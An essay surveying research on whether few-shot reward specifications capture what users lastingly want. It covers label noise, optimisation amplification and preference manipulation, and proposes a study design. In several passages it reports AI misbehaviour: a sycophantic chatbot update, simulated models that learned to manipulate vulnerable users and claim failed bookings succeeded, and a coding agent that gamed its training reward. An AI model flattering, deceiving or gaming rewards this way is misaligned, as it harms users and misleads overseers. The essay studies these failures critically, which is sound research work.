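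### What the user would endorse

Another view is that a preference has authority if the person endorses it on reflection, wherever it came from. Someone could show our user both sets of samples, tell her that her answer depended on which set she saw, and ask which style she stands by. She might say that the timid applicants had made her needlessly anxious, and choose the polite agent. Or she might say that they had reminded her how often she undersells herself, and keep the stubborn one. In that case the samples caused her preference, but she considers them a good reason for it. The best argument for this view is that she has the strongest claim to decide which influences on her were irrelevant.

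Supporters of reflection disagree about how much is necessary. Some philosophers appeal to what a person would want if she were fully informed and had thought everything through. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that it is far from clear how to build a system that follows such an abstract principle.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, ask how a person will judge events later. They propose a limit on regret,

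D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where τ is everything that happens up to time T, θ_T is what the person prefers at that time, and D measures how much she would then prefer an alternative that had been readily available. The limit, ε, is the amount of regret that the designers are willing to tolerate. Our user's agent should therefore choose a style that she will still be content with at time T. The result may depend on the date, because she could be delighted with her salary after a week and sorry about the bad feeling after a year.

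Armstrong, whose work with Mindermann examined how hard it is to tell people's wants from their mistakes, relies on much briefer reflection. *One-step hypothetical preferences* starts from the observation that people have only a few of their preferences in mind at any moment. A short prompt, such as a friend's question or something on television, can bring others to mind. Armstrong proposes that an AI system estimate how a person would judge things after each of many possible prompts. Some prompts would raise issues new to the person, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe.

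Each prompt must be short, and the system must treat it as the first one the person receives in a given period, perhaps a week. These restrictions limit how much the system can change her values while learning about them. Because most of the prompts are hypothetical, she also can't give a careless answer and then defend it for the sake of consistency.

Armstrong admits that the answers will often contradict one another depending on the wording and timing, especially on unfamiliar issues. When a reader asked whether the method reveals hidden preferences or forces people to choose, Armstrong replied that it does "a bit of both". But the contradictions follow a pattern, so they contain information too. In our case, the system would predict that the user will want a stubborn agent after she reads about timid applicants and a polite one after she reads about pushy applicants. From both answers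 together, it could infer that she is afraid of underselling herself and also cares about being on good terms with her manager.

The agent still needs a way to combine the answers, which Armstrong leaves as a separate problem. Suppose the system generates 100 imaginary sets of samples and follows the majority of the predicted answers. The agent will be stubborn if 70 of the sets feature timid applicants, and polite if 70 feature pushy ones. The designers' choice of imaginary samples would then determine how the agent behaves, just as the choice of real samples did. And because nobody asks the user most of the questions, the predictions depend heavily on the model's existing assumptions about people.

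### Values and social norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems because people construct them from something more basic. A preference only ranks one option above another. It doesn't record the reasons for the ranking, so a system can't tell how it should extend to new situations. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, which in our case would go like this:

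1. *Evaluate.* The user judges each style by separate values, such as income, fairness and courtesy.
2. *Commensurate.* She weighs these values against one another, as far as she can.
3. *Decide.* She chooses a style in the light of the result.

The samples changed how she weighed her values, but probably not the values themselves. An agent that learned only that she prefers stubborn negotiators might be just as stubborn when arranging a holiday with her friends. Learning why she wanted stubbornness would give it better grounds for behaving differently with them.

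Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a reward function, with its single score, can still work for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. They think a general assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which everyone with a stake should help set. It would still learn each user's preferences, but those standards would govern how it used them.

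A good assistant also recognises that some choices are hard. It would admit that it doesn't know which negotiating style is better for our user, explain the likely benefits and drawbacks of each, and leave the decision to her. It would also respect other people's interests, so it might refuse to lie to the employer even if she asked it to.

These standards would rule out many bad agents, but an agent can be firm or friendly without breaking any of them. If the user has no time to decide whether a friendlier tone is worth $1,000, the agent can't work out the answer from these standards.

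Social norms can also be unjust, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. Kanwal and Tran cite research on how gender inequality shapes people's willingness to speak up for themselves. If employers expect women to be agreeable, an agent that follows prevailing norms might negotiate politely for a woman and cost her money. The working mother in Kwon and colleagues' salary example needs a livable wage, so she would have good reason to object to such an agent.

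Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and they try to set limits on that influence. They describe preferences as having four layers (momentary wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values) and propose five constraints, including the limit on regret:

| Constraint | What it requires | In the salary case |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system doesn't cause too much conflict between the layers | The agent doesn't win a raise in a way that clashes with how she wants to treat people |
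| Reflective endorsement | The person doesn't later regret what happened | She is still content with the negotiation at the chosen date |
| Bounded influence | The system doesn't change her preferences too much or too fast | Reading the samples moves her only a little towards either style |
| Epistemic integrity | The system doesn't add to the factual errors behind her preferences | The samples don't exaggerate how often stubbornness works |
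| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open | The agent checks with her before it accepts or refuses a final offer |

The last constraint is the most useful in our case, since the system has good reason to be unsure. Bounded influence is harder to apply because it compares a person's preferences with what they would have been under some baseline. If the baseline is that the user reads no samples, she may have no view about negotiating styles, and almost any view she forms after reading them will count as a large change. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the context. For an educational system, it might be a human tutor. A comparable baseline here might be an experienced adviser who describes a few typical negotiations, but someone would still have to decide which negotiations are typical.

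They also admit that their constraints don't determine what a system should do until somebody decides which changes in a person's preferences count as improvements.

### Whether reflection also constructs preferences

One objection to reflective endorsement is that reflection also constructs preferences. When our user compares the two sets of samples, she may side with the one she read last. Her later judgment is no more neutral, because the agent may have helped shape it. Wu's experiment, in which people defended AI answers they had rejected, also shows that people can endorse something very easily.

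Careful reflection by an expert raises the same doubt. The statistician Leonard Savage, who developed a leading theory of rational choice, gave answers that violated it when he first saw the Allais paradox. The paradox involves two choices, one between Gambles 1 and 2 and the other between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage preferred Gambles 1 and 4, and examined this combination by imagining a lottery with 100 tickets:

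| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble Savage takes, so he decided to ignore them. For the other 11 tickets, both choices are between a certain $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain $500,000, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and said he had corrected an error.

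Infante and colleagues reply that he had only introduced a third choice and used it to overrule one of the others. He was entitled to do so, but nothing shows that his reasoning led to the only correct answer. Another person might have trusted her first reactions and rejected the theory.

Bernheim and Rangel argue more generally that asking someone which of her own choices should count raises the same question about her answer. Suppose someone plans to refuse dessert but orders it when the waiter comes. If we ask her beforehand which decision should count, her answer is also a decision made beforehand, so it isn't neutral between the two. We could then ask her whether to count the answer she gives beforehand or the one she gives when the waiter comes, and so on, but there is no natural place to stop.

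These arguments refute the idea that reflection uncovers a preference that was there all along. They are less damaging to the idea that reflection can give a preference authority, because authority doesn't depend on when the preference began. Our user now knows that the samples swayed her, which she didn't know when she first answered. The agent has more reason to act on a preference she forms with this knowledge than on one she formed without it.

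How much better her second answer is depends on whether she would still reach it if she reflected differently. Suppose she settles on politeness whichever set she rereads first and whoever asks her. Her preference is then new, like a cut-off that an Ultimatum Game user works out on the spot, but it doesn't depend on anything irrelevant. If she instead always sides with the set she read last, her reflection hasn't settled the question, and her second answer deserves no more weight than her first.

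The user can still decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count acts of will, such as resolving to pursue a particular career, among the reasons people act on. A client can tell her lawyer to settle a case even if she thinks fighting on would be just as reasonable, and the lawyer doesn't need proof that she always wanted to settle. Similarly, the user can say, "I could go either way, but be polite this time." That goal is hers because she chose it knowing what had swayed her. But the instruction covers only this negotiation, and the agent shouldn't treat it as evidence that she prefers politeness in general or would give up $2,000 for it.

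## What happens when an agent optimises an unstable specification

People with unsettled preferences usually act on them inconsistently, but an agent trained on their labels acts consistently. The Ultimatum Game user thinks about fairness on most days and money on the others, so if she played every game herself, she would reject middling offers four days in five. She labels her examples on one day, though, and if she is thinking about money that day, the agent will accept every middling offer from then on.

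### From one session to thousands of episodes

Further training can't correct this accident because the labels are fixed before training starts. Playing thousands more games makes the agent follow the labels more exactly but adds no information about the user.

Training also turns slight preferences into consistent behaviour. A user who rejects $2.80 only 55 percent of the time may get an agent that rejects it every time, because the agent always takes the action with the higher estimated reward. Language models usually train with a penalty for moving away from their original behaviour, which weakens this effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works out what happens under this penalty if stress or distress slightly changes what people prefer while they are labelling.

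Suppose that their state raises the chance of preferring answer A to answer B from 50 to 53 percent. By the Bradley–Terry formula, A gains a lead of log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12 points. The best policy under the penalty then multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by

e^(0.12/λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, a model that would have given each answer half the time now gives A 77 percent of the time. If λ is 0.05, it gives A 92 percent of the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data on how much people's states affect their labels, so the three-point shift is only an illustration. But the arithmetic applies to any small push in a consistent direction.

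Collecting more labels in the same sitting does little to remove such a push. If any two labels have a correlation of ρ, then n of them are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use this formula for workers who share an employer and working conditions, but one person's labels from one afternoon also have a lot in common. With a correlation of 0.3, ten labels are worth 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 3.3.

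### How much of the apparent gain lasts

We can calculate what the user loses. Let the score of each behaviour be

S = L + T,

where L is how much she lastingly prefers it and T is a temporary part that belongs to the labelling session. Measure both from the average behaviour, so that each averages zero. The agent tries many behaviours and keeps the one with the highest S. That behaviour probably has a high L, but it probably also got lucky with T, just as the top mark in an exam usually reflects some luck as well as knowledge.

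If L and T are independent and follow bell curves, the average lasting value of a behaviour with score s is

s × var(L) / (var(L) + var(T)),

where var is the variance, a measure of how widely the values spread. When the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. The user can therefore expect half of the apparent gain to vanish when she judges the agent on another day. The same fraction is the correlation we would find between her scores from two separate sessions.

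Here is the equal-variance case, measured in standard deviations of L:

| Behaviours the agent chooses from | Apparent gain | Lasting gain | Lasting gain with a perfect specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The specification overstates the gain by a factor of two, and the gap widens as the agent searches harder. But the user gets 71 percent of what a perfect specification would have given her, and searching harder still helps her. If these assumptions hold, an unstable specification can be well worth optimising.

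The fraction varies by question. The user may always want to reject $0.22, in which case almost all of the gain there will last. If she has no lasting view about $2.80, var(L) is zero for that choice, and the agent gains nothing for her by getting it "right".

The assumption about bell curves also matters, because the session may greatly raise the scores of a few behaviours. Suppose a user labels negotiations just after a maddening phone call and loves any in which the agent hangs up. One behaviour in 500 includes hanging up, which adds 10 points to its score but has no lasting value. An agent that chooses from ten behaviours has a 2 percent chance of finding one of these, while an agent that chooses from 1,000 has an 86 percent chance. If it finds one, it will almost certainly pick it. Searching 1,000 behaviours instead of ten therefore leaves the user worse off, as the average lasting gain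 falls from about 1.1 to about 0.6.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the same danger in language models. Mild optimisation changes behaviour according to average rewards, but under strong optimisation, rare answers with extreme rewards can outweigh the average and reverse the direction of the change.

### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu, who ran the choice blindness experiment with AI answers, also tested how corrupted labels affect reward models. The dataset had 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers, each labelled with the answer a person had preferred. Wu swapped the labels on a random 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of the pairs, trained reward models on the altered data, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

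Wu measured the strength of the reward signal by how much higher the preferred answer scored than the other one, on average. Swapping 16.3 percent of the labels halved this gap for a model with 86 million parameters, while halving it for a model with 2 billion parameters required swapping 32.6 percent.

Accuracy was much less sensitive to swapped labels. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20 percent and 4.5 points with 30 percent. With half swapped, the labels contained no information, and accuracy fell by 17.4 points to the level of guessing.

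A 10 percent swap changed the model's prediction on about 11 percent of the test pairs. Nearly as many predictions went from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so the changes mostly cancelled out in the average, and a developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss them. They would not cancel out for a user whose specification happened to depend on the predictions that became wrong.

Random swaps shrink the better answer's lead in a reward model's scores, but they don't systematically favour the worse answer. If people choose A over B 95 percent of the time, swapping 16 percent of the labels reduces A's share to 81 percent. That halves A's score lead from 2.9 points to 1.4, but an agent that takes the highest-scoring action would still choose A.

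Systematic swaps did more damage. When Wu reversed the closest 30 percent of pairs, the reward signal nearly disappeared in both models. Reversing the clearest 30 percent left it largely intact. In the smaller model, reversing the closest pairs changed 40 percent of predictions, while reversing the clearest pairs changed 23 percent.

This is worrying because people are least consistent on close calls. But someone with no preference between two answers would reverse her choice about half the time, and Wu reversed every choice. The result is also surprising, since one would expect wrong labels on clear cases to mislead a model more. It would be good to see the result repeated on other data.

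Wu then tested *best-of-N selection*, a form of optimisation in which a language model writes N answers and the one a reward model scores highest is selected. For each of 200 prompts, the reward models selected from up to 64 answers, and a reward model trained on the uncorrupted labels scored the selected answers. When the training labels were clean, selection raised this second score by 0.335. When half were swapped, selection brought essentially no improvement, although the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of answers grew.

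Those scores were bound to rise, because the highest of 64 random numbers is almost always higher than the highest of two. A rising proxy score is therefore no evidence that a user is getting more of what she wants. An ordinary accuracy check would have shown that this particular model did no better than chance. Its scores weren't random, however. Longer answers tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.39), so the model had defaulted to a bias of its own when the labels contained nothing to learn.

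The judge makes the benefit of clean labels look larger than it was. It had learned from the same data as the clean model it was judging, so the two probably shared many mistakes, and the 0.335 is more an apparent gain than a lasting one. Wu also selected only from existing answers and didn't train an agent on the rewards.

The percentages don't carry over to few-shot specifications either. Random swaps largely cancel out among 160,800 labels, but they may not among three.

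### When the agent can change the user

So far, the user's preferences have varied independently of the agent. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider agents that can change those preferences. They replace the single reward function with a separate one, R_θ, for each cognitive state θ the person could be in. The agent's actions can move the person between states.

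In one of their examples, an AI system decides each day whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it doesn't, he returns to his natural state. These are the rewards, according to the state that Bob is in when the system acts:

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

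Bob starts in his natural state. Suppose that the system maximises the total reward over H days, using whatever reward function Bob has on each day:

R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₁(a₁) + … + R_θ_H−1(a_H−1),

where a is the system's action and θ is Bob's state. Doing nothing earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories every day costs 100 on the first day and earns 100 on each later day, for a total of 100H − 200. Over two days, doing nothing wins by 20 to 0. Over three days, conspiracy theories win by 100 to 30, and over a month they win by 2,800 to 300. The system does better by changing Bob than by serving the Bob it started with, even though he objects at first.

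A few-shot specification written once avoids this particular incentive. If a saved prompt supplies the rewards, changing the user's later opinions can't raise the score. The system instead maximises

R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₀(a₁) + … + R_θ₀(a_H−1),

where θ₀ is the state she was in when she labelled the examples. If Bob writes his specification in his natural state, the system will never show him conspiracy theories.

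If Bob writes his reward function during a brief enthusiasm for conspiracy theories, the system will show them to him every day. If he recovers by chance and no longer wants to see them, the system will turn him back into a conspiracy theorist, because the saved reward function still gives 100 points for showing them. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob to update the reward function may not help, since by then he may sincerely ask for more of the same.

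A fixed specification can give an agent a reason to change the person who wrote it. In another of the paper's examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. An assistant that follows his original ambition will encourage him until he succeeds, and keep encouraging him after he comes to hate being a poet.

Respecting the user's original preferences isn't enough, as Carroll and colleagues show with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge when she's tired, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to keep nudging her. The rewards and the effects of each action are the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would side with the energised Diana and the natural Bob. No rule that looks only at the rewards and how actions change them can give both answers.

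Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, such as using the person's final judgement or the preferences she would have developed without the system. They conclude that each one either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious objective allows an action plan only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. This rule protects Bob, but it also stops the trainer from ever nudging Diana.

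Making the agent look fewer days ahead isn't a reliable solution. It would stop the agent from converting Bob, because converting him makes the first day worse, but an agent that optimises only for today will use clickbait that ruins a reader's trust by next week.

These are toy examples with invented numbers, and they assume that the designers know every reward function a person might have. They prove that an objective can fail in this way, but they don't show how often real systems do. An assistant that talks to its user every day has far more opportunity to change her than an agent that splits $10 with a stranger does.

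### Systems trained on momentary approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

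One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its tests before the launch had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it because of the positive results from users. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

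We can't tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs ratings, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. We also don't know whether the people who liked the model in the test later changed their minds or other people disliked it from the start. But the case shows that a company may mistake approval in the moment for approval of the result, even when it has far more feedback than any few-shot user can provide.

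Ratings of Anthropic's Claude partly fit the same pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. The rate was well below average when there were signs that a user's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted. It was above average when the signs were of distorted beliefs about reality, perhaps because people who hold a false belief don't know it's false. These figures come from different conversations, so they don't show whether any user changed their mind.

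Shapira and colleagues explain how training strengthens such a bias. Suppose that a share p of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake and that these answers score d points higher on average than answers that correct it. When the penalty λ is large, so that optimisation is weak, training raises the share of agreeing answers by about

p(1 − p)d / λ.

If half the answers agree with the mistake, d is 0.4 and λ is 2, the share that agree rises by 5 percentage points. A model that almost never agrees with the mistake will barely change, because training has few such answers to reinforce.

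One test used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, publicly available reward models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Optimisation therefore strengthens whatever the reward favours, whether the reward reflects a user's passing mood or a general liking for agreement, but it isn't harmful in itself.

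Optimising for approval can also produce behaviour that nobody intended. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a test in which three versions of a chatbot each answered at least a million prompts from real users. Versions trained more heavily to earn "Love" reactions received more of them. But the most heavily trained version also began ending conversations unnecessarily, possibly because people often leave a friendly reaction when they say goodbye.

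Simulations suggest that an agent can learn which users to exploit. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on thumbs ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). In one setting, some users approved when the chatbot encouraged them to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2 percent of users did so, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. In another setting, a booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant instead learned to talk customers out of travelling.

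The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and told the simulated users how to respond, so these results can't show how common such users are. But they suggest that personalisation could make the problem worse. A model trained on everyone's ratings has to detect a user's weakness before exploiting it, whereas an agent trained for one person can have that person's weakness built into its reward.

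Developers who keep collecting feedback may notice when an agent is optimising the wrong thing. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, trains its Composer agent on interactions with real users. *Real time RL for Composer* reports that the agent learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. It also learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded those attempts. Cursor fixed the second problem by counting broken commands as failures, and it treats each such exploit as a bug report. A user who labels three examples and leaves the agent to train gives no further feedback. If her labels reflected only her mood that afternoon, the training software would still record an agent that learned them perfectly as a complete success.

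## How to test whether a specification belongs to the user

If a specification reflects what a user wants, it should stay much the same on another day, with other examples, in another question format and with another language model. Most studies of these factors have changed only one or two of them. A stronger test would change all four for the same people and then ask them to judge the resulting agents.

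### A study that varies everything

Suppose that researchers recruit 60 people who want an agent to negotiate for them:

1. In the first session, each person writes four short specifications. She works with two sets of sample negotiations, one with more timid negotiators and one with more pushy ones. For each set, she writes one specification by labelling single negotiations "yes" or "no" and another by picking the better of two.
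2. Six weeks later, she does the same with new negotiations of the same two kinds.
3. Two language models read all eight specifications. This produces 16 reward functions per person, and each one scores the same 30 test negotiations.
4. The researchers train agents on one specification from each session. They also train one on another participant's specification and one on the task description alone. Some weeks later, she rates transcripts from all four without knowing which agent is which.

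Using two models is important because they may interpret the same labels differently. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that the choice of model was most often the largest source of variation in automated scoring, while rerunning the same model contributed much less.

Researchers should toss a coin to decide which set of samples each person sees first. In experiments by Ariely and colleagues, an arbitrary first price influenced the prices people gave later. If people who started with timid negotiators still want more stubborn agents than the other group does six weeks later, the first set helped create a preference that now looks stable. Without the coin toss, the researchers would mistake this effect for a difference in personal taste.

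### Calculating the user's share

Generalisability theory is a statistical method for dividing variation in measurements among its sources. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) gives the example of a writing exam, where marks depend on the student but also on the essay topic and the rater. Topics and raters are *facets*, conditions that the examiner could have chosen differently. In the negotiation study, the facets are the occasion, example set, format and model.

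The researchers first subtract each test negotiation's average score across the whole study. This removes tastes that everyone shares, along with anything both models assume about everybody. They then divide the remaining variance into six parts. These numbers are invented:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| User (U): personal tastes that persist whatever else changes | 0.40 |
| Occasion (O) | 0.05 |
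| Example set (E) | 0.15 |
| Format (F) | 0.10 |
| Model (M) | 0.10 |
| Remainder (R): chance and combinations of the above | 0.20 |

If an agent trains on the average of several reward functions, the user's share of the variation is

U / (U + O/n_O + E/n_E + F/n_F + M/n_M + R/n),

where n_O is the number of occasions, n_E the number of example sets and so on, and n is the number of reward functions in the average. For a single specification read by one model, every n is 1 and the user's share is 0.40/1.00, or 40 percent. Averaging all 16 reward functions raises it to 0.40/0.6125, or 65 percent.

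She can get most of that gain with much less work. If she writes only two specifications, on different days with different samples and formats, and both models read them, the share is about 62 percent. The researchers couldn't tell which change made the difference, but a designer who just wants a better specification doesn't need to know.

The formula counts a shift that affects everyone as an error, because an agent's behaviour depends on the scores themselves. If one format makes everybody's agent too stubborn, it has distorted every specification, even if the users' order from least to most stubborn is unchanged. Brennan makes a similar distinction for an exam with three essay topics and two raters. The exam's reliability is 0.74 if only the students' ranking matters, but 0.68 if the marks themselves matter, because a hard topic then counts as an error even when it lowers everyone's mark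 equally.

The share can be low even when every reward function is accurate, because U will be small if all 60 people want nearly the same thing. The researchers should also ask people to label the 30 test negotiations themselves, which would help separate tastes people share from assumptions the models share.

### What the method has found

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) used this approach in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*. They had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces twice, a week apart. Among the women asked for their own taste, personal taste accounted for 46.5 percent of the variation in ratings of artworks, and error for 22.6 percent. Counting only these two parts, the user's share of a single rating is about 67 percent for artworks and about 59 percent for faces.

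So people can have fairly repeatable personal tastes even in unfamiliar art. But participants rated the same pictures on the same scale both times, so a taste they formed during the first session would also count as repeatable.

Changing the question format can greatly change the preferences measured. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) measured AI models' stated preferences about their own treatment, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. Hung asked about 15 outcomes in five question formats, repeating each question so that it was asked five times. Among the five models with complete data, 87.6 percent of the variation that distinguished one model from another changed with the format. The model's share, which corresponds to the user's share here, was 5 percent for one format asked once and 35 percent for the whole design.

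Hung calculated that asking each question ten times instead of five would raise this figure only to 38 percent, while using ten formats instead of five would raise it to 52 percent. People may be much more consistent than these models, but the same arithmetic applies whenever format affects the answers more than chance does.

### What the results would mean

Here is how to interpret the main possible results of the negotiation study:

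| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Her reward functions agree whatever changes, and she prefers her own agents | She has a preference that doesn't depend on how researchers ask |
| They differ mainly between example sets or formats | The way of asking created part of the specification |
| They differ mainly between models | The models are filling gaps in her labels |
| They differ mainly between sessions | Her preference changed or was never settled |
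| She likes the agent trained without examples just as much | Her tastes are typical, or the models ignored her labels |

If a user's specifications differ between two sessions, a third would help explain why. If her new specification matches the second but not the first, she probably changed her mind. If it matches neither, she probably has no settled preference.

The coin toss can detect whether the first example set influenced her, but even the best result can't show that she had the preference before the first session. Only evidence from before the study, such as how she handled past negotiations, could show that.

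### What single tests miss

With the invented variances, we can calculate how closely two of a person's reward functions would agree if researchers changed only one thing:

| What changes | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| Occasion | 0.75 |
| Format | 0.70 |
| Model | 0.70 |
| Example set | 0.65 |
| All four | 0.40 |

A retest alone would therefore make the specification look almost twice as stable as it is, because anything that stays the same, including a bias, adds to the agreement. Memory could raise the figure further if she recognises the examples and repeats her old answers. New examples and a gap of several weeks reduce this problem.

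Agreement between formats can also mislead if the formats are too similar. In Hung's study, asking models to choose between two outcomes and asking them to predict that choice gave almost identical results (a correlation of 0.99). But the models' choices were essentially uncorrelated (0.01) with the results of a format that offered points at a rising cost. A few-shot study should likewise compare formats that require different kinds of thinking, such as labelling offers and naming a minimum.

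A user can answer consistently and still mean something different from what the designers mean. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the designers meant something else. She would pass every consistency check. To find such misunderstandings, researchers have to ask people how they interpret the question.

Her satisfaction with the agent is weak evidence too, because choosing something may make a person like it more. In the classic experiments on this effect, people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate them again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, warn of a serious flaw in this method, which Chen and Risen had identified. People may choose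 the item they already liked slightly more, and the second ratings would then move apart even if choosing had changed nothing.

Blind ratings prevent a user from favouring an agent because she knows it's hers. But if writing the specification gave her a taste for stubbornness, she will prefer the stubborn agent even without knowing it's hers. To detect this, the researchers would have to check whether people who saw different samples first also prefer different agents.

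### A dialogue that helps users reflect

Some systems try to improve the user's answers by helping her think. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes one called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. It starts with a value such as "respectful". The user then watches varied examples of an agent's behaviour and explains whether each one fits the value.

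In the first study, a blue agent gathered apples on a grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner. If a user objected when the agent entered a neighbour's orchard, the system might suggest that she cared about boundaries. It would also offer alternatives, such as whether the agent picked up garbage or took other agents' apples. She could accept or reject these suggestions and explain the first examples again. The system then asked about the example it was least sure of. A language model judged new behaviour using the whole conversation as its prompt.

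After the dialogue, each participant labelled 50 new cases. Blair and colleagues used 20 of these to compare the system with a version of Kwon and colleagues' method that had no reflective dialogue, and the other 30 to train a small neural network for each person:

| Study | Participants | With dialogue | Without dialogue | Network trained on 30 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful behaviour | 21 | 68% | 59% | 59% |
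| Self-driving car dilemmas | 9 | 65% | 53% | 79% |

The first row shows balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on "respectful" and "disrespectful" cases so that guessing scores 50 percent. The system did better with four examples per person than the network did with 30. In the car study, the system had six examples per person and did much worse than the network. The 95 percent confidence interval for the benefit of the dialogue was also wide in that study, from 4 to 27 points.

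These gains don't show whether the dialogue uncovered preferences or formed them. According to Blair and colleagues' longer 2024 version, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, the comparison method used only what participants had said before reflecting, but the test labels came afterwards. If the dialogue changed someone's idea of respect, the comparison method was predicting her new standard from her old one. The system's gain in accuracy could then come from the dialogue changing what she wanted, but it would look like a better understanding of her.

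Some participants changed their standards. Many started with simple ideas, such as staying in your own orchard, and added to them as they saw more examples. Blair and colleagues report that the system's suggestions "actively shaped" people's definitions of respect. Seven of the 21 participants went back and re-explained their first examples.

In the car study, only one of the nine people did so, yet accuracy rose. Blair and colleagues infer that reflection also helps people communicate views they already hold. That is plausible, but the dialogue also gave the language model more text, and the sample was small.

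It's also unlikely that the suggestions dictated everyone's answers. Participants in the first study used 12 different criteria for respect, and only one pair used exactly the same ones. However, the system tailored its suggestions to each person, so it could have pushed people in different directions. A better test would randomly assign participants to receive suggestions about either garbage or stolen apples, and have everyone label the same cases before the dialogue and again some weeks later. If the two groups ended up with different ideas of respect, the suggestions would have helped form them.

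Blair and colleagues might not see this as a failure, since they designed the system to help people construct preferences. But a designer should then vary the suggestions and check whether a user reaches a similar view each time.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

A designer can also make the agent rely less on the specification, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose in *Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. She prefers dirt paths to grass and never thinks about lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. A robot that takes her reward literally may later drive into lava.

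Inverse reward design instead treats the reward she wrote as evidence about the reward she wants. It assumes that

P(stated reward given true reward) ∝ e^(βV),

where V measures how good the robot's behaviour in the training environment would be, by the true reward, if it followed the stated one. The number β is larger if Alice is better at writing rewards. Combining this with a prior gives a probability for each possible true reward. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour where there is no lava, so her choice can't distinguish between them. The robot then considers a sample of plausible rewards and picks the plan with the best worst case.

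The same reasoning could help the Ultimatum Game user whose labels, all for $10 splits, fit both a $3 cut-off and a 30 percent one. Suppose that a proposer now offers her $20 out of $100. With invented rewards, the agent's options are:

| Action | If she meant $3 | If she meant 30 percent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Reject | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ask her first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

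A cautious agent asks the user questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't test such questions, but they expect them to be key to dealing with badly specified goals.

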